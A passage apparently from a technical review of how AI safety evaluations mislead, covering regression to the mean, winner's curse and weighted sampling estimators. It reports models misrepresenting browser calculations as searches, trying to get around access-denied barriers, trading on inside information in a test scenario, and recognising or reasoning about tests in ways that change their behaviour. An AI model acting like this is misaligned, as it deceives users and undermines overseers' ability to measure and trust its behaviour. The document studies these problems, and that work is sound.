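| Extremism | none | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Calibration removes most of the inflation. Seven of the nine forecasts are within a factor of about two of the measured rate, and for violence, self-harm and harassment they are more accurate than estimates from random traffic. But little of this accuracy comes from the challenging prompts. In those three categories the slope is shallow, so each forecast stays within roughly 20% of the earlier models' average rate in production. Using that average alone would have been about as accurate.

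For sexual content and violent wrongdoing, the slope is negative. Among the three earlier models, those that did worse on the challenging prompts did better in production, so the formula predicts a lower production rate from a worse score. GPT-5.4 had almost the same unsafe share for sexual content as GPT-5.1, and the formula forecast almost the same production rate as GPT-5.1's, about 54, but the actual rate was twice that. Each line is fitted to only three points, so a negative slope may be due to chance, but a developer in March 2026 had no more points to use.

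The formula also doesn't work for a failure rate of zero, because zero has no logarithm. The researchers avoided this by adding half a failure to each count and one to the number of prompts. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so its forecast depends on how many prompts OpenAI used. That forecast was 16 times too low. For extremism, all three earlier models had no failures either, which left no real slope to fit, and the forecast was tens of times too low.

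### Limits of the evidence from random traffic

Random traffic gives far better estimates than uncorrected scores on challenging prompts, but it did not beat simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2. Before seeing the production data, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the forecasts from their simulation on random traffic would be more accurate than this assumption. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the actual counts. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and the test of their hypothesis gave a p-value of 0.66.

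Many of the rates had hardly changed between the two models, so the old rate was often already a close estimate of the new one. The simulation came closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. The researchers put most weight on the large changes because those matter most when deciding whether to release a model. However, selecting those categories favours any alternative to the old rate, which is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each of them. A developer also doesn't know before release which categories will change.

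Forecasts from random traffic were more accurate than forecasts from calibrated challenging prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). This result is not confirmatory, because the researchers found and corrected a mistake in how they had computed the challenging-prompt forecasts after seeing the production data. The correction improved those forecasts. Before it, random traffic had given the more accurate forecast in eight of nine categories (p = 0.006). The simulation forecasts also date from after GPT-5.4's release, because the researchers improved their pipeline in April 2026, though they did so before looking at the outcomes.

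The largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a steep fall, but the behaviour became three times as common.

Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to the simulated environment. They reran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own production conversations, so that users' requests stayed the same, and still found large errors when they compared the results with its real replies. If the simulation had matched production perfectly, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. A random sample removes selection bias, but the model must also behave in the test as it would in use, which is difficult to achieve when replies depend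 on tools. OpenAI has since changed the pipeline, and in the GPT-5.6 card it reports a median error of 1.2 when simulating a model that was already deployed.

The rate in production also changes while the model stays the same. In the typical category, weekly rates varied more within a single deployment than the average rate changed from one deployment to the next. OpenAI changed its instructions to the models during this period, and users' habits may have changed too. The accuracy of a forecast can therefore vary from month to month.

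The measured rates all depend on the graders, and grader errors matter most when harm is rare. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 adds about 10 incidents per 100,000, while the measured rate for graphic violence is only 13.7. On the challenging prompts, where 16.9% of answers were unsafe, the same error rate would make no visible difference. The true inflation factors are larger than those in the table if many production incidents are false alarms, but smaller if graders miss a larger share of the harm in ordinary conversations than in difficult ones. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 card that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. When it investigated a low jailbreak score for GPT-5.2 Instant, it found that some of the errors were the grader's.

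Researchers outside OpenAI can't sample its traffic, so Williams and colleagues tried a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who shared their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. They drew 100,000 conversations at random and had three of the models rewrite the last reply. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent OpenAI traffic. They were right about which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

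The WildChat result suggests that for estimating a rate, avoiding selection matters more than having recent data. Estimates from WildChat were typically off by less than threefold, even though the conversations were two or three years old and came from users of much weaker models. The challenging prompts came from OpenAI's own users but overstated GPT-5.4's rate at least 60-fold in every category where they elicited any harmful outputs. WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, though, so it may be a poorer guide to other companies' models. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's hidden reasoning, which the graders used to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error for those categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant.

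### Selection and test recognition

A safety test can also misstate the real rate of harmful outputs because the model may recognise the test and behave differently. OpenAI's post on simulated deployment lists this as a separate problem from selection. Handwritten scenarios about deception have both problems, but a test can have either one alone. For example, ordinary exam questions are easy to recognise even if nobody picked them to cause failures.

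Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from tests or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. The traditional tests were recognizable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

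This measure only shows whether a model can spot a test when asked, so the researchers also looked for *metagaming*, where a model reasons unprompted about how someone will grade or monitor it. GPT-5.2 did this in 62% of runs on tests for scheming and 76% of runs on tests for cheating, but only 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of simulated ones.

The traditional tests in this experiment did not include the challenging prompts, so nobody has reported how often models recognise those prompts as tests. Recognition probably explains little of their inflation, because they are real conversations, like the prefixes in the simulation, and OpenAI says that recognition isn't a problem for its tests built from production traffic. The main difference between the two samples is that OpenAI chose the challenging prompts for past failures and drew the prefixes at random. GPT-5.4 produced graphic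 violence in response to 16.9% of the challenging prompts and about 0.01% of the random sample.

This comparison also suggests that ChatGPT's additional safeguards, such as filters on the model's output, are very unlikely to explain a gap of a hundredfold or more. OpenAI runs the challenging prompts without these safeguards, so they could account for some of the gap. But the simulation leaves them out too, and its rates were close to those in production for most types of disallowed content.

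Models' ability to recognise tests is a greater concern when the scenarios are artificial, particularly when the model works as an agent with tools. This concern is also likely to grow. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, according to its system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Models can behave better or worse when they recognize a test, so an evaluator can't assume that recognition will cancel out the effect of selecting difficult prompts. The usual worry is that models behave better, which would make a test understate harm and partly offset that effect. In December 2026, OpenAI reported a case of the opposite, from a study of whether models respect warnings that block their way during a task. Models that often engaged in metagaming respected the warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI's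 experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what a model believes the test is for.

OpenAI also found that models with better scores on that test still tended to behave better in production. This is more encouraging than the 7 out of 13 for challenging prompts, but it concerns only one kind of behaviour, and the tendency may not hold for a given pair of models.

GPT-6 Astra also behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in both a targeted test and a simulated deployment, but the targeted test showed a larger improvement. In that test, which measured whether agents respect barriers such as access-denied errors, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%, more than a threefold reduction. For the simulation, OpenAI used more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, where serious misbehaviour of any kind was very rare. GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer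 flags for such behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, roughly a twofold reduction.

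## What happens when prompts are chosen because a model has already failed on them?

OpenAI's challenging prompts come from past failures, whereas a harm classifier can flag a prompt before any model has answered it. The order matters because a language model can give a harmful answer to a prompt once and a harmless one the next time. An evaluator who keeps only the prompts that produced harmful answers will get many risky prompts, but also some ordinary ones on which the model happened to fail. When the model answers them all again, many of the chance failures don't recur and the failure rate drops, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

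### A worked example with 290 failures

Suppose a test has 10,000 prompts. A model fails 1% of the time on 9,000 of them and 20% of the time on the other 1,000. In one run, it fails on about 90 of the low-risk prompts and 200 of the high-risk ones. The evaluator keeps those prompts for further tests.

| Test | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| First run, all 10,000 prompts | 290 | 2.9% |
| First run, the 290 selected prompts | 290 | 100% |
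| Second run of the same model on the 290 | 41 | 14% |
| A different model on the 290, with the same overall rate but unrelated failures | 8 | 2.9% |

In the second run, the model fails on about 40 of the 200 high-risk prompts and one of the 90 low-risk ones. The failure rate falls from 100% in the first run to 14% in the second, although nobody has changed the model. A third run would give about 14% again.

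If a classifier had picked the 1,000 high-risk prompts beforehand, the model would have failed on about 20% of them in both runs. Even a poor classifier causes no drop in the failure rate between runs, as long as its flags don't depend on the answers in either run.

The size of the drop depends on how much the prompts differ in risk. If *μ* is the average failure probability across all prompts and *σ*² is its variance, the expected failure rate when the failed prompts are rerun is *μ* + *σ*²/*μ*. In the example this is 0.029 + 0.112, or about 14%. If all prompts were equally risky, the variance would be zero and the rate would fall to 2.9%. If the model always failed on some prompts and never on the others, the rate would stay at 100%.

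Selecting prompts this way also makes comparisons between models unfair, as the last row of the table shows. The two models are equally safe across the 10,000 prompts, but the one used for selection fails about five times as often on the 290. Both rates are correct for those prompts, but the evaluator searched for only one model's weaknesses.

### How much of a failure is luck

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, 5,694 safety prompts five times each, and then 150 times each in a separate experiment. The share of unsafe answers was 7.5% in both experiments, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. Five runs were enough to measure the average rate, but chance largely determined which of the less risky prompts showed a failure.

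Luck seems to matter more for safer models. Gemma 3n E4B gave unsafe answers only 0.63% of the time. In the first five runs, 84 prompts produced at least one unsafe answer, but eight of those produced none in the next 150 runs, compared with seven of Qwen's 771.

Some recorded failures are also mistakes by the automated judge. One of the researchers checked 200 answers and disagreed with about a fifth of the judge's "unsafe" verdicts. If such mistakes are random, most will disappear on a rerun. But if the judge wrongly calls nearly every answer to a prompt unsafe, that prompt will stay in the test and count against every model.

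Chance in training also affects which questions a model gets wrong. *Beat the AI* (2020) describes a set of reading questions that people wrote to defeat BERT, an early language model. The set includes only questions that BERT got wrong, so BERT's score on it was zero by design. The researchers then retrained BERT on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The new copy got 19.7% of the questions exactly right.

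This kind of luck can mislead an evaluator who has rerun the old model. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) trained a small model to predict what short programs print. One exam had 889 programs whose output the model had failed to predict in all four attempts. In a later run, the untrained model got 12 of them right. After one round of training, four versions of it got between 92 and 131 right, which looks like clear progress over the 12 from the rerun.

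But on a second exam, which Schröder had not selected based on the model's failures, the first round raised the average score only from 8.3% to 8.7%. Retraining had changed which programs the model got right. On the first exam, almost any such change looks like a gain, because the model could lose at most 12 correct answers but could correct 877 wrong ones. Two further rounds brought real improvement, raising the score on the second exam to 16.7%.

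### Ways to reduce the effect

Sampling several answers per prompt before selecting reduces the drop in failure rate on retesting but doesn't eliminate it. In the 10,000-prompt example, suppose the model answers every prompt five times, giving 50,000 answers instead of 10,000, and the evaluator keeps the prompts with at least two failures. This leaves about 272 prompts, of which 97% are high-risk, compared with 69% after a single run. The failure rate on them is about 45% in the runs used for selection and 19% in a fresh run.

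The baseline should be a fresh run of the old version, as in the earlier test of a memory feature. If retraining halves every prompt's failure probability, the old and new versions will fail on about 14% and 7% of the original 290 prompts, which correctly shows the halving. But a fresh baseline doesn't correct for failures that retraining merely moves to other prompts, as Schröder's first exam shows.

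Selecting prompts with several models makes a comparison between those models fairer. If the evaluator keeps every prompt on which either of the two models in the table failed once, the set grows to about 572 prompts, and each model fails on about 8.4% of them in a fresh run. A third model with the same overall failure rate but unrelated failures would still fail on only 2.9%, so the set favours any model that wasn't used to select it.

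The evaluator can also add a control set of prompts drawn at random from the original 10,000. On 1,000 such prompts, each of the two models would fail about 29 times. The margin of error on the difference would be about 1.5 percentage points, small enough to show that the 11-point gap on the 290 prompts doesn't hold generally. If retraining only moves failures to other prompts, the control set will still show them.

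Evaluators can also use old failures to train a predictor. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the results of the five runs and scored each prompt with a version trained without that prompt or its close relatives. Among the prompts on which Qwen had not yet failed, the highest-scoring tenth contained 25% of the failures that later appeared in the 150 runs. A prompt's own results don't affect its score, so the classifier doesn't favour prompts on which the model failed only by chance. It still learns one model's weaknesses, so a test built with it could be unfair to that model.

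### Tests filtered by one model

This unfairness appears in older tests of language understanding. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four ordinary test sets and removed the questions that a given model found easy. They repeated this with each of 18 models as the filter and tested all 18 on the remaining questions each time. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when it was the filter, and none rose. The copies used for filtering and testing were trained separately, so the penalty came from weaknesses that copies of the same base model share.

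Filtering also narrowed the differences between models. On one test set, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. With scores so close together, a few lucky answers can change a model's rank, and the ranking did vary a lot with the choice of filter. Stronger filters also left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed about the right answer. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a diverse group of models, but say this would not solve the problem of disputed questions.

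Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used a similar filter to build *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge. They rejected questions that leading models answered correctly, which partly caused the low scores at launch, when the best model scored 8%. Anthropic now reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, a rise too large for regression to the mean to explain.

### A medical safety test filtered by refusals

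If a filter keeps prompts that models handled well, the bias should be in the opposite direction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built *JMedEthicBench*, a Japanese test in which a simulated user tries to get unethical medical advice over several turns. From 3,350 harmful questions, they kept the 1,935 that at least two of five filter models refused. The filter models came from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, so the test might make other models from those families look too safe. The bias could be weak, because the final test used longer conversations built from the questions and mostly newer versions of the models.

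Liu and colleagues looked for it by comparing 15 models from the five families with three models from other families, Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2. On a ten-point safety scale, the 15 averaged about 7.3 and the other three averaged 6.2, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.30).

This test could have detected only a very large bias. Judging by the published family averages, scores vary between models with a standard deviation of at least 1.5 points. The difference between the 15 models from the five families and the three outsiders then has a standard error of about 0.95 points, so the test has 80% power only if the bias is at least roughly 2.7 points. If the true bias were 1.1 points, the observed gap, power would be only about 20%. Adding more models from the five families would help little, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only three outsiders. With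 15 outsiders, the test could reliably detect a bias of about 1.5 points.

Liu and colleagues also resampled the models to calculate a 95% interval for the gap, which was 0.03 to 2.11 points. The interval barely excludes zero, and it is probably too narrow because there were only three outsider models to resample. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limited power, and the data are compatible with both no bias and a bias of two points.

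A clear gap would also have been hard to interpret, because Claude and GPT models may simply be safer. The other eight models from the filter families averaged 5.96, slightly below the average for models outside those families.

Comparing each model with itself avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues used this comparison to check whether models did better on conversations written by their own family. After adjusting for difficulty, they found that Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by Claude, while Gemini and Qwen models showed no clear difference. They could similarly study the filter by comparing each family's scores on questions its own filter model had refused with its scores on questions that only other families' models had refused.

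### Reporting the best of many scores

Selecting the best result causes the opposite error, known as the *winner's curse*. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model, each on its own batch of 1,000 flagged prompts, and every version has a true failure rate of 4%. The best version will typically show a rate of about 2.9%. A fresh test of that version will probably give about 4%, so a developer who releases it and reports the first score understates its failure rate. A red-teamer who tries 20 jailbreaks and reports the success rate of the best one overstates the danger.

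Public rankings of models have the same problem. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck inflates the top score on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random subsets of the tasks, ranked the models again on each subset, and measured how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After scaling this difference to the full number of tasks, they subtracted between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points from the top scores. The largest correction was for a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

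On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the correction lowered the two leading models' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. This 0.9-point change is small, but it is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's record score in 2025. To check their method, Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of the tasks and scored them on the other half. The winners' scores fell by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced this error to 0.73 points.

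The problem also arises when developers try many instructions for one model and report the best score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) with 11 models on mathematics and law questions. The best score was too high by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the search method. Luck explains only part of that gap, because the reference they used gives some weight to every candidate instruction instead of only the best. They propose choosing instructions on one part of the data, scoring them on another, and averaging over many such splits.

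Reusing a small test many times causes much larger errors. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better. When every round used the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions, compared with 1 to 5 points higher when the test had 256 questions. When the loop started from an already good instruction, scores on the 16 questions rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on new questions fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other.

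Hu and Tang removed the average error by testing the first and final instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so a developer would need a few hundred new questions to measure a small gain. All three studies mainly measured accuracy or answer quality, and the size of the error could differ for rare harms.

Both kinds of selection can affect a single claim. Suppose a developer takes the 290 failed prompts, tests five new versions that are no safer than the old model, and reports the best. Its failure rate will be about 12%, which looks like a dramatic improvement on the original 100%.

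### When selected prompts become public or part of training

Evaluators often publish prompts that caused failures so that others can repeat the test. A model's behaviour on the published wording may be a poor guide to its behaviour in similar situations. In one scenario published in 2024, a model acts as a stock trader under pressure and has a chance to trade on inside information. Researchers later wrote 200 versions of the prompt with the same meaning and ran each 100 times on several models.

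Llama 3.3 engaged in insider trading in more than 85% of runs with the published wording, but in about 1% of runs with shorter versions. Qwen 3 did so in about 30% of runs with slightly shorter versions and in none with much shorter ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused in every run. With 100 runs per prompt, these differences are too large to be due to chance. An evaluator would conclude that Llama 3.3 almost always breaks the rule if they used only the published prompt, and almost never if they used only short versions.

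The researchers suspect that the published prompt had entered the models' training data and created a weak spot, but they did not show this. Versions about as long as the original also caused more failures, so length or detail may be part of the explanation. Training on a published safety prompt might instead teach the model to refuse that prompt, making it look safer than it is. Testing many wordings, some of them unpublished, would help in either case.

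Suppose a developer trains the model from the first example until it never fails on the 290 failed prompts, and its behavior on the other prompts stays the same. The failure rate on those 290 prompts falls from 14% to zero, but the overall failure rate falls only from 2.9% to about 2.5%. This is because, without the training, a new run of all 10,000 prompts would produce about 290 failures, and only about 41 of them would be on those prompts. To find out whether the training helps on other prompts, the developer could train on half of the 290 and test the old and new versions on the other half, along with a random control set.

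## How can the true rate be recovered from a selected sample?

An evaluator who tests mostly risky prompts can still estimate the rate of harmful output across all traffic, but only if every prompt in the target population had a known chance above zero of entering the sample. This chance is called the prompt's *inclusion probability*, and the evaluator can use it to weight the results and correct for the oversampling of risky prompts.

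Several of the samples described above don't meet this condition. A red-teamer who writes 50 attacks can't work out what chance each real prompt had of being among them. A conversation that earlier models handled well had no chance of becoming one of OpenAI's challenging prompts. But an evaluator who runs a classifier over a log of one million prompts, then draws at random from both the flagged prompts and the unflagged ones, knows every prompt's inclusion probability.

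### Weighting each result

Suppose the evaluator tests model A on 1,000 of the 50,000 flagged prompts and 1,000 of the 950,000 unflagged ones. Each flagged prompt had a 1 in 50 chance of selection, so each flagged result stands for 50 prompts, and each unflagged result stands for 950. If 40 flagged answers and no unflagged answers are harmful, the estimate is 40 × 50 = 2,000 harmful answers per million prompts, or 0.2%.

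This is the *Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, which two statisticians published in 1952. Let *yᵢ* be 1 if the answer to prompt *i* is harmful and 0 if not, let *πᵢ* be the prompt's inclusion probability, and let *N* be the number of prompts in the population. The estimated rate is

(1/*N*) × Σ *yᵢ*/*πᵢ*, summed over the sampled prompts.

The estimator is *unbiased*, meaning that it equals the true rate on average over repeated samples. The proof takes two lines:

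Prompt *i* adds *yᵢ*/*πᵢ* with probability *πᵢ* and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds *πᵢ* × *yᵢ*/*πᵢ* = *yᵢ*.

Adding up all *N* prompts and dividing by *N* gives (1/*N*) Σ *yᵢ*, which is the true rate.

The proof requires every *πᵢ* to be greater than zero, but it requires no assumptions about the classifier, so a bad classifier makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. If every prompt has the same inclusion probability, the weights are all equal and the estimate is the share of harmful answers in the sample, as with OpenAI's random production samples.

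An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value in any one sample. Here, the 1,000 unflagged prompts will produce no harmful answers about 82% of the time, and the estimate will then leave out the 190 harmful outputs in the unflagged part of the population. In most of the other samples, there will be a single harmful answer, which will add 950 to the estimate.

### Dividing the tests between the groups

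Drawing a chosen number of prompts from each group is called *stratified sampling*. As before, *f* is the flagged share, and *h* and *u* are the harmful rates on flagged and unflagged prompts. With *n*₁ flagged and *n*₂ unflagged tests, the variance of the estimated overall rate is

*f*²*h*(1 − *h*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *f*)²*u*(1 − *u*)/*n*₂.

For a fixed total number of tests, this variance is smallest when each group gets tests in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. This rule is called *Neyman allocation*. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no result is √[*p*(1 − *p*)], which is about 0.196 for model A's flagged prompts and 0.014 for its unflagged ones. Multiplying by the groups' shares of the population gives 0.0098 and 0.0134. Flagged prompts should therefore get 0.0098/(0.0098 + 0.0134), or about 42% of the tests, although they make up only 5% of the population.

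The table shows how precisely 10,000 tests would measure model A's overall rate of 0.219% under different splits.

| Share of tests on flagged prompts | Standard error (percentage points) | Random prompts needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.046 | 10,400 |
| 20% | 0.027 | 31,000 |
| 42% | 0.023 | 40,500 |
| 50% | 0.024 | 39,500 |
| 90% | 0.044 | 11,400 |
| 99% | 0.135 | 1,200 |

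The best split across the groups cuts the variance to about a quarter of that from random sampling, which roughly halves the margin of error, from about 0.09 points to 0.05. Sampling the groups in their natural proportions is almost no more precise than random sampling.

The evaluator can't calculate the best split exactly, because it depends on the rates the test measures. A rough guess from a pilot or an earlier model is usually good enough. If the guess for the unflagged rate were ten times too low, the rule would put about 70% of the tests on flagged prompts, and the variance would still be a third of what random sampling gives.

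Selection reduced the number of prompts needed to detect the difference between models A and B by a factor of 23, but the gain is only fourfold for estimating the overall rate. The comparison could ignore unflagged prompts because A and B behave alike on them, whereas the estimate has to include them. Unflagged prompts account for only 9% of model A's harmful outputs, but under the best split they contribute 58% of the variance, because each harmful answer found among them represents about 164 prompts. An evaluator who knew that unflagged prompts never led to harm could test only flagged prompts and regain the 23-fold reduction.

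### What untested prompts can hide

If the evaluator skips the unflagged prompts and counts their harm as zero, Model A's estimated overall rate is 5% of 4%, or 0.2%, which is only slightly too low. Model C's estimate is also 0.2%, but it gives harmful answers to 0.15% of unflagged prompts, so its true rate is 0.34%. The evaluator can't tell from the flagged results which estimate is badly wrong.

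Testing *n* unflagged prompts and finding no harmful answers puts an upper limit on the rate of harmful answers among unflagged prompts. If the true rate is *u*, the chance that all *n* answers are harmless is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *u* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 1,000 harmless answers, the unflagged rate could still be 0.3%, which is more than model A's rate across all traffic.

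Suppose a developer wants to show that unflagged prompts add no more than 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate, or 100 harmful outputs per million prompts. Unflagged prompts make up 95% of traffic, so 0.95 × 3/*n* must equal 0.0001, which means the model has to answer 28,500 unflagged test prompts without a single harmful output. Model A would almost certainly fail, because its unflagged prompts add 0.019 points. It would give about six harmful answers in 28,500 tests, and an evaluator who saw six would estimate that unflagged prompts add between 0.007 and 0.044 points.

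The usual formula understates the standard error when a group shows no failures. In the earlier sample of 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged prompts, using zero for the unflagged rate makes that group's estimated variance zero. The evaluator would then report a standard error of 0.031 points when the real one is 0.053. Reporting the 3/*n* bound for the unflagged group separately is safer.

### Very large weights

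In the last row of the table, 9,900 tests go to flagged prompts and only 100 to unflagged ones, so each unflagged result stands for 9,500 prompts. In about 98% of samples, all 100 answers to unflagged prompts are harmless and the estimate is close to 0.2%. In the other 2%, one harmful answer raises the estimate to about 1.15%, nearly six times as high. The average over many samples is still correct, but an evaluator has only one sample, which may be one with the inflated estimate.

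The problem can be worse if each item has its own inclusion probability based on a classifier's score. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe such a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. It measures how often users see posts that break the rules, rather than how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, but the statistics are the same. Every day, the system samples posts with probability proportional to

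views × (score^γ + *ε*),

where the score is a classifier's estimate of risk, γ sets how strongly the sample tilts towards risky posts, and *ε* is a small constant that keeps every post's chance above zero. Posts with no score get a stand-in, such as the day's median. A language model then labels the sampled posts, and weights undo the tilt. In a year of daily use, violating posts made up 6 to 11 times as large a share of these samples as of samples based on views alone.

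Dobi and colleagues also simulated different tilts with 10,000 labels each. Raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval about 46% narrower, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by about another 15%. But at γ = 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a violating post with a low score occasionally entered the sample with a very large weight. With a worse classifier and γ still at 1, the intervals widened by up to 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, as expected from the proof.

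A common warning sign is a low *effective sample size*, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the last row of the table, it is only about 111 for 10,000 tests. But it is a poor measure of precision when the tilt is well chosen. The best split has an effective sample size of about 6,400, yet it is as precise as 40,500 random prompts. Pinterest's dashboards therefore also show how many violations each sample contains.

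### Active testing

An evaluator can also let a second model set the selection probabilities, a method called *active testing*. The motivation in *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) was that labels for test data can be as expensive as labels for training data. The second model, or *surrogate*, predicts the tested model's loss on each item. The evaluator draws items with a high predicted loss more often, labels them one at a time, and can retrain the surrogate on the new labels before choosing the next item. Without weights, this procedure would usually make the tested model look worse than it is.

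Ideally, the evaluator would sample each item in proportion to its true loss. Every weighted result would then equal the true average, so a single test would be enough. Nobody knows the losses beforehand, so the gain depends on how well the surrogate predicts them.

The weights are more complicated than in the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, because the probabilities change after every draw and no item can be drawn twice. With *N* items in the pool and a budget of *M* labels, the *m*th item drawn gets the weight

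1 + [(*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)] × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1],

where *q* is the probability with which the evaluator drew it. If all the remaining items were equally likely, the weight is 1. For the first of 100 draws from a pool of 1,000, an item with twice the average chance gets a weight of 0.55, and an item with a tenth of the average chance gets 9.1.

In the adaptive tests based on item response theory, only the most informative prompt has any chance of selection at each step. In active testing every remaining prompt keeps some chance, so the evaluator can estimate the rate itself. (An evaluator can apply similar weights to the many answers a model might give to one prompt, as in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026).)

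### How well active testing works on language models

The gains so far have been useful but modest. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) tested versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 3 on text classification, such as deciding whether posts from a white supremacist forum contained hate speech. Their surrogates learned from a few labelled examples in the prompt and could be a tenth the size of the tested model. The resulting estimates of the loss typically had 25% to 50% less error than estimates from the same number of randomly chosen items.

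Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tested their method on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, one of which included images. It needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same precision. On one benchmark, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 chosen at random.

One reason for failure is that language models are often confident when they are wrong. *Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on medical and science questions. Favouring the questions on which the model seemed least certain gave nearly twice the estimation error of random sampling overall. The paper's best method had about 40% less error than random sampling. It turned each question into a true-or-false statement and adjusted for overconfidence.

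Overconfidence does more damage when each item has its own weight. If the surrogate has low uncertainty on a question that the tested model gets wrong, that question is unlikely to be selected and gets a very large weight if it is. Liu and colleagues found that versions of active testing with individual weights did no better than random sampling on any of their four benchmarks. Their method has a smaller model answer each question ten times, sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning, and approximates Neyman allocation across the groups. All questions in a group share one weight, so a single bad prediction can't produce an extreme weight.

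Wrong labels can also make active testing fail. In one experiment by Berrada and colleagues, on sentences from film reviews, active testing did badly with a 70-billion-parameter surrogate. They found that 75% of the 45 items on which the tested model had the highest loss were mislabelled. Active testing is designed to select items where the model and the labels disagree, so it also selects many mislabelled items. Removing those 45 items reduced the problem, and removing the 136 items with the highest loss, about two-thirds of them mislabelled, solved it. An evaluator who samples for high predicted harm should likewise expect the sample to include many items that the judge has mislabelled.

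*AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) includes a test of truthfulness, which is among the closest to safety of the tests in this group of studies. The method groups prompts by the model's internal activity and chooses prompts whose confidence scores match those of the group. It had the lowest error of six methods in 26 of 32 settings, but its error on Llama 2's truthfulness was about twice that of the best method. It picks prompts within a group by a fixed rule instead of at random, so its estimates are not guaranteed to be unbiased.

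Evaluators who have records of earlier models can use them as the surrogate. The method in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) predicts a new model's result on every question from the results of earlier models. The estimate is the average prediction plus a weighted correction for each prediction that turns out to be wrong. Good predictions keep the corrections and the variance small, and the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are bad. On two collections of benchmarks, the method matched the precision of random sampling with up to five times fewer questions.

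Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine active testing with a similar correction based on an inexpensive model's labels. The variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the estimate from the model's labels and the estimate from the true labels, so a correlation of 0.9 would remove 81% of it. But too strong a correction can increase the variance, and they tested the method only on images and tabular data.

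A good surrogate could save much more on rare harms than on ordinary benchmarks, but none of these studies measured a rare harm. Neyman allocation helps most when the groups have very different standard deviations. If a model answers 60% of one half of a benchmark correctly and 90% of the other half, the best split reduces the variance by only 17% compared with random sampling. That is close to what Liu and colleagues found when they gave the allocation rule the true standard deviations. For model A, the harmful rates in the two groups differ by a factor of 200, and the best split reduces the variance by 75%.

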